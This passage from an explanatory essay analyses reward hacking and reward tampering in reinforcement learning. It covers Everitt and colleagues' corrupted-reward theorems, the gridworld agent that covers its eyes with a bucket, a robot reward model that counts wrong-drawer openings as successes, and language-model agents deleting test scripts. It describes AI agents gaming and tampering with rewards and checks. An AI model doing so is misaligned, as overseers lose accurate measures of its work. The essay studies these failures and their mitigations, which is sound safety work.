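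Everitt and colleagues state their theorem in terms of regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its world. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the example, the worst agent loses 1 point per step and the coin-tosser loses 0.5, the least the theorem allows.

Engineers usually know more than this theorem assumes. If at most one of the two readings can be wrong, world B is impossible. In the remaining possibilities, both places are worthless, only the shower is valuable, or both are valuable. The shower is at least as good as the kitchen in all three, so the robot can safely trust its sensor.

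A single fault can still greatly reduce the true reward if the reward values are different. Suppose the kitchen correctly reads 0.9, while the shower reads 1 but has a true reward of 0. A robot that chooses the higher reading loses 0.9 points per step. Everitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. Up to four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one false tile read 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the false tile. With four good tiles available, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.009.

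An agent can do just as badly even if it knows its readings may be false. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, it can have nearly the worst possible regret, because it has no other evidence.

In their model, the agent sees which state each action leads to, so it can learn the real dynamics by acting, but nothing it does reveals the true reward. This is a formal reason to expect faulty measures to outlast faulty physics. However, the model assumes that the agent always perceives its own state correctly, and they leave open the case where it doesn't.

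### The tomato gridworld and reward tampering

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square cells, where an agent can alter its own observations. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and when the agent enters that cell, it wears the bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

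Both learning methods they tested learned to use the bucket. A plant that nobody waters again has about a 5 percent chance of staying wet through a 100-step episode (0.97^100), so an agent that stays in the bucket can earn the maximum reward while almost the whole garden dries out. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that it hasn't turned on a sprinkler. A sprinkler and a bucket would produce the same readings, like worlds A and B.

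*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits an incorrect reward function, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. The CoastRunners boat was gaming its reward. The paper's possible example of tampering is Super Mario World, where players can run their own code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward function prevents gaming, but preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

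The bucket falls between the two. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides tampering into changes to the reward function and changes to the information it receives. An agent tampers with that information if it changes how the observations relate to the task by more than the designers intended. Turning a camera may be acceptable, but covering it with a bucket is not. The paper also counts such tampering as a form of gaming, so the categories overlap. By its definition, the hand that hovered in front of an object arguably tampered with the judges' information, although it did not alter the judges or their records. GenProg's deletion of the correct answers is closer to changing the reward function itself.

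In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that existing agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. That judgement is now out of date, because language-model agents have since deleted test scripts.

Even a simple agent can discover tampering by luck. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that could tamper with its reward by moving into a particular region, as if holding down a button. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this, but the arm consistently learned to do so with a standard learning method once one of its targets happened to be inside the region.

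### What a real trial reveals

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists impossible behaviour as the symptom of a simulator bug. It recommends recording measures of real task performance separately from the training reward to catch reward hacking. Without a separate measure, an exploit can look like progress even in a trial on a real robot.

The published training recipe for Robometer, the camera-based reward model, ends an attempt when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the simulated attempts of the wrong-drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues found that the estimate exceeded this threshold in 73 percent of actual successes and 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures. If engineers had used the same threshold to judge the trials on the real arm, and it had made the same errors there, they would have accepted a higher percentage of wrong-drawer failures than of actual successes.

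| Policy on the real arm | Actual success rate | Success rate the engineers would record |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 15.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 34.3% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 23.5% |

These recorded rates leave out any credit for attempts that opened neither drawer, so they may be too low. The engineers would conclude that training on Robometer had more than doubled the success rate and worked better than training on the simulator's record. In the actual trials, the policies trained on the simulator's record did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

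Further training on the real robot would increase the contrast. Leike and colleagues point out in the gridworld paper that an agent can earn more reward by learning to cope with an unfamiliar environment, but gains nothing by correcting a faulty reward. If the jittering Open Ant policy kept learning on a real floor, the jitter would earn little reward, so training would probably remove it. But a robot that kept learning from Robometer would still be rewarded for opening the wrong drawer.

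An independent check can be small. If 5 percent of recorded successes are false, a person who checks 59 recorded successes at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. If 20 percent are false, 14 checks are enough. But the person must be able to recognise a false success, and the people judging the simulated hand's grasp could not.

### Is the common view true by definition?

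The claim that measurement exploits carry over to reality and dynamics exploits don't is partly true by definition. If a behaviour scored just as well in reality, it wouldn't count as a dynamics exploit. And when an agent learns in the world where it will work, as Layzell's radios did, every exploit it finds counts as a measurement exploit.

However, the definitions don't determine what a particular policy will do. The policies that opened wrong drawers in simulation might have failed on the real arm because its camera images looked different or its drawers were stiffer, so Luo and colleagues had to run them to find out. The definitions also don't show how often each kind of exploit occurs or whether anyone will notice it.

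### Repairing and cross-checking the measure

Engineers can fix faulty measures as well as faulty physics. Luo and colleagues had Robometer score redrawn images in which only the objects named in the instruction had moved. Training in simulation then raised wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 percentage points instead of 10.9, and success rose by 14.1 points. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues accepted that developers of simple systems could often correct such faults without much harm.

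However, a repair removes only the flaw that someone has found. The hide-and-seek researchers added walls and a penalty to stop agents from running away. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents then discovered bugs in the physics.

Cross-checking can catch flaws that nobody has identified. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can learn the value of one place while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose reports from both places agree that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower is worth 1. If this were false, both places would be giving false reports. If the robot knows that at most one place can be faulty, it can therefore believe the reports.

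More generally, they prove that the agent can learn the true reward if it can get reports on each state from a place known to be reliable, or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of faulty ones. With one possible fault, three places are enough, because two correct reports outnumber a false one.

The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. It doesn't cover a mistake that all the judges share, and Amodei and colleagues warn that one bad behaviour may score well on several measures at once. In an example from Luo and colleagues, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points for policies trained on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, compared with 1.6 points for those trained on the simulator's record. Robometer would have been a poor independent judge of the difference, because its average score rose by similar amounts for the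 two groups, 0.057 and 0.062 respectively.

Where cross-checking isn't possible, an agent can optimise less strongly. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among options whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. In the grid experiment with four good tiles and one false one, a random choice among the five would earn 0.72 on average. Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, while Q-learning earned 0.009. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38. The method therefore works best when good options greatly outnumber false ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilising could have helped in CoastRunners, where circling scored only about 20 percent more than racing.

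### Flaws that stay behind

A measurement flaw can be as specific to one system as a physics bug. NetHack's false Oracle depended on that game's rules for hallucination, and GenProg's misread crash depended on two programs interpreting the same number differently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* includes a test based on real failures of motion sensors in legged robots. A simulated agent got a large bonus if it was moving fast and its contact force exceeded a limit. Agents trained with this bonus earned less true reward than those trained without it. A real robot could exploit the same flaw only if its sensor failed in the same way.

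Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking in large models is no longer just a collection of "localized implementation bugs". Under their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a reward reduces complicated aims to a simple score, so very different results, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Strong training then favours whichever is easier to produce. If this is right, a new measure will probably have flaws too, but not necessarily the same ones as the old measure.

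Whether a flaw carries over from simulation to reality depends on which components engineers reuse. They normally leave behind a hand-written physics engine and its success checker. But they can use a reward model such as Robometer with a real camera, and its flaws then carry over.

False physics in a learned simulator can also affect a real robot if the robot uses the simulator to plan its actions. Singh found that even the released ANYmal D simulator predicted none of eight falls by the policy trained in it. A robot that planned with this simulator might repeatedly choose movements that made it fall. But a fall is easy to notice, unlike when a robot opens the wrong drawer and Robometer counts it as a success.

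### Mistaken assumptions about the world

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2020, argue that exploits of simulator bugs matter even though reality has no such bugs. They attribute these exploits to a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer makes a false assumption about the world and the agent exploits it. The walker's designer had assumed its legs were solid. Similarly, the designer of a real traffic system might assume the routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a capable agent could find one. Designers often don't realise they are making such assumptions, and the risk grows as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

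The tendency to make and find such mistakes carries over here, but the simulator bug itself does not. The traffic example also differs from the walker because the routing software is part of the world where the system works. An agent that exploited a security hole in that software would keep the benefit until someone fixed the hole.

Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* makes a similar distinction. In robotics, the difference between simulation and reality blocks some of the worst exploits, and physical movement is slow compared with computation. The essay argues that "sim=real" for agents that manage email or bank accounts. These agents already act in the environment they could exploit, and they get feedback quickly. The common view is therefore more reassuring about robots than about software agents.

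*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the newest theoretical work, calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. It proves that if policies can vary continuously, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or ranks them all as equal. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for faulty rewards in 2022. When there are only finitely many policies, under mild conditions there is always an imperfect but useful reward that causes no reversals. The same conditions don't guarantee that there are imperfect but useful dynamics that cause none, so in this respect faulty physics is harder to make safe than a faulty reward.

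The paper also proves that every exploit of faulty dynamics has a counterpart in reward hacking, but not the reverse. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because the proof takes two policies that the simulator ranks wrongly and constructs a new reward that reverses their order. It doesn't show that the original reward was faulty. The reverse can fail when designers want the agent to press a right-hand button but reward it for pressing the left-hand one. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, changing the physics doesn't change the reward.

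A reversal can also be very small, and the theorems don't show that training will find one.
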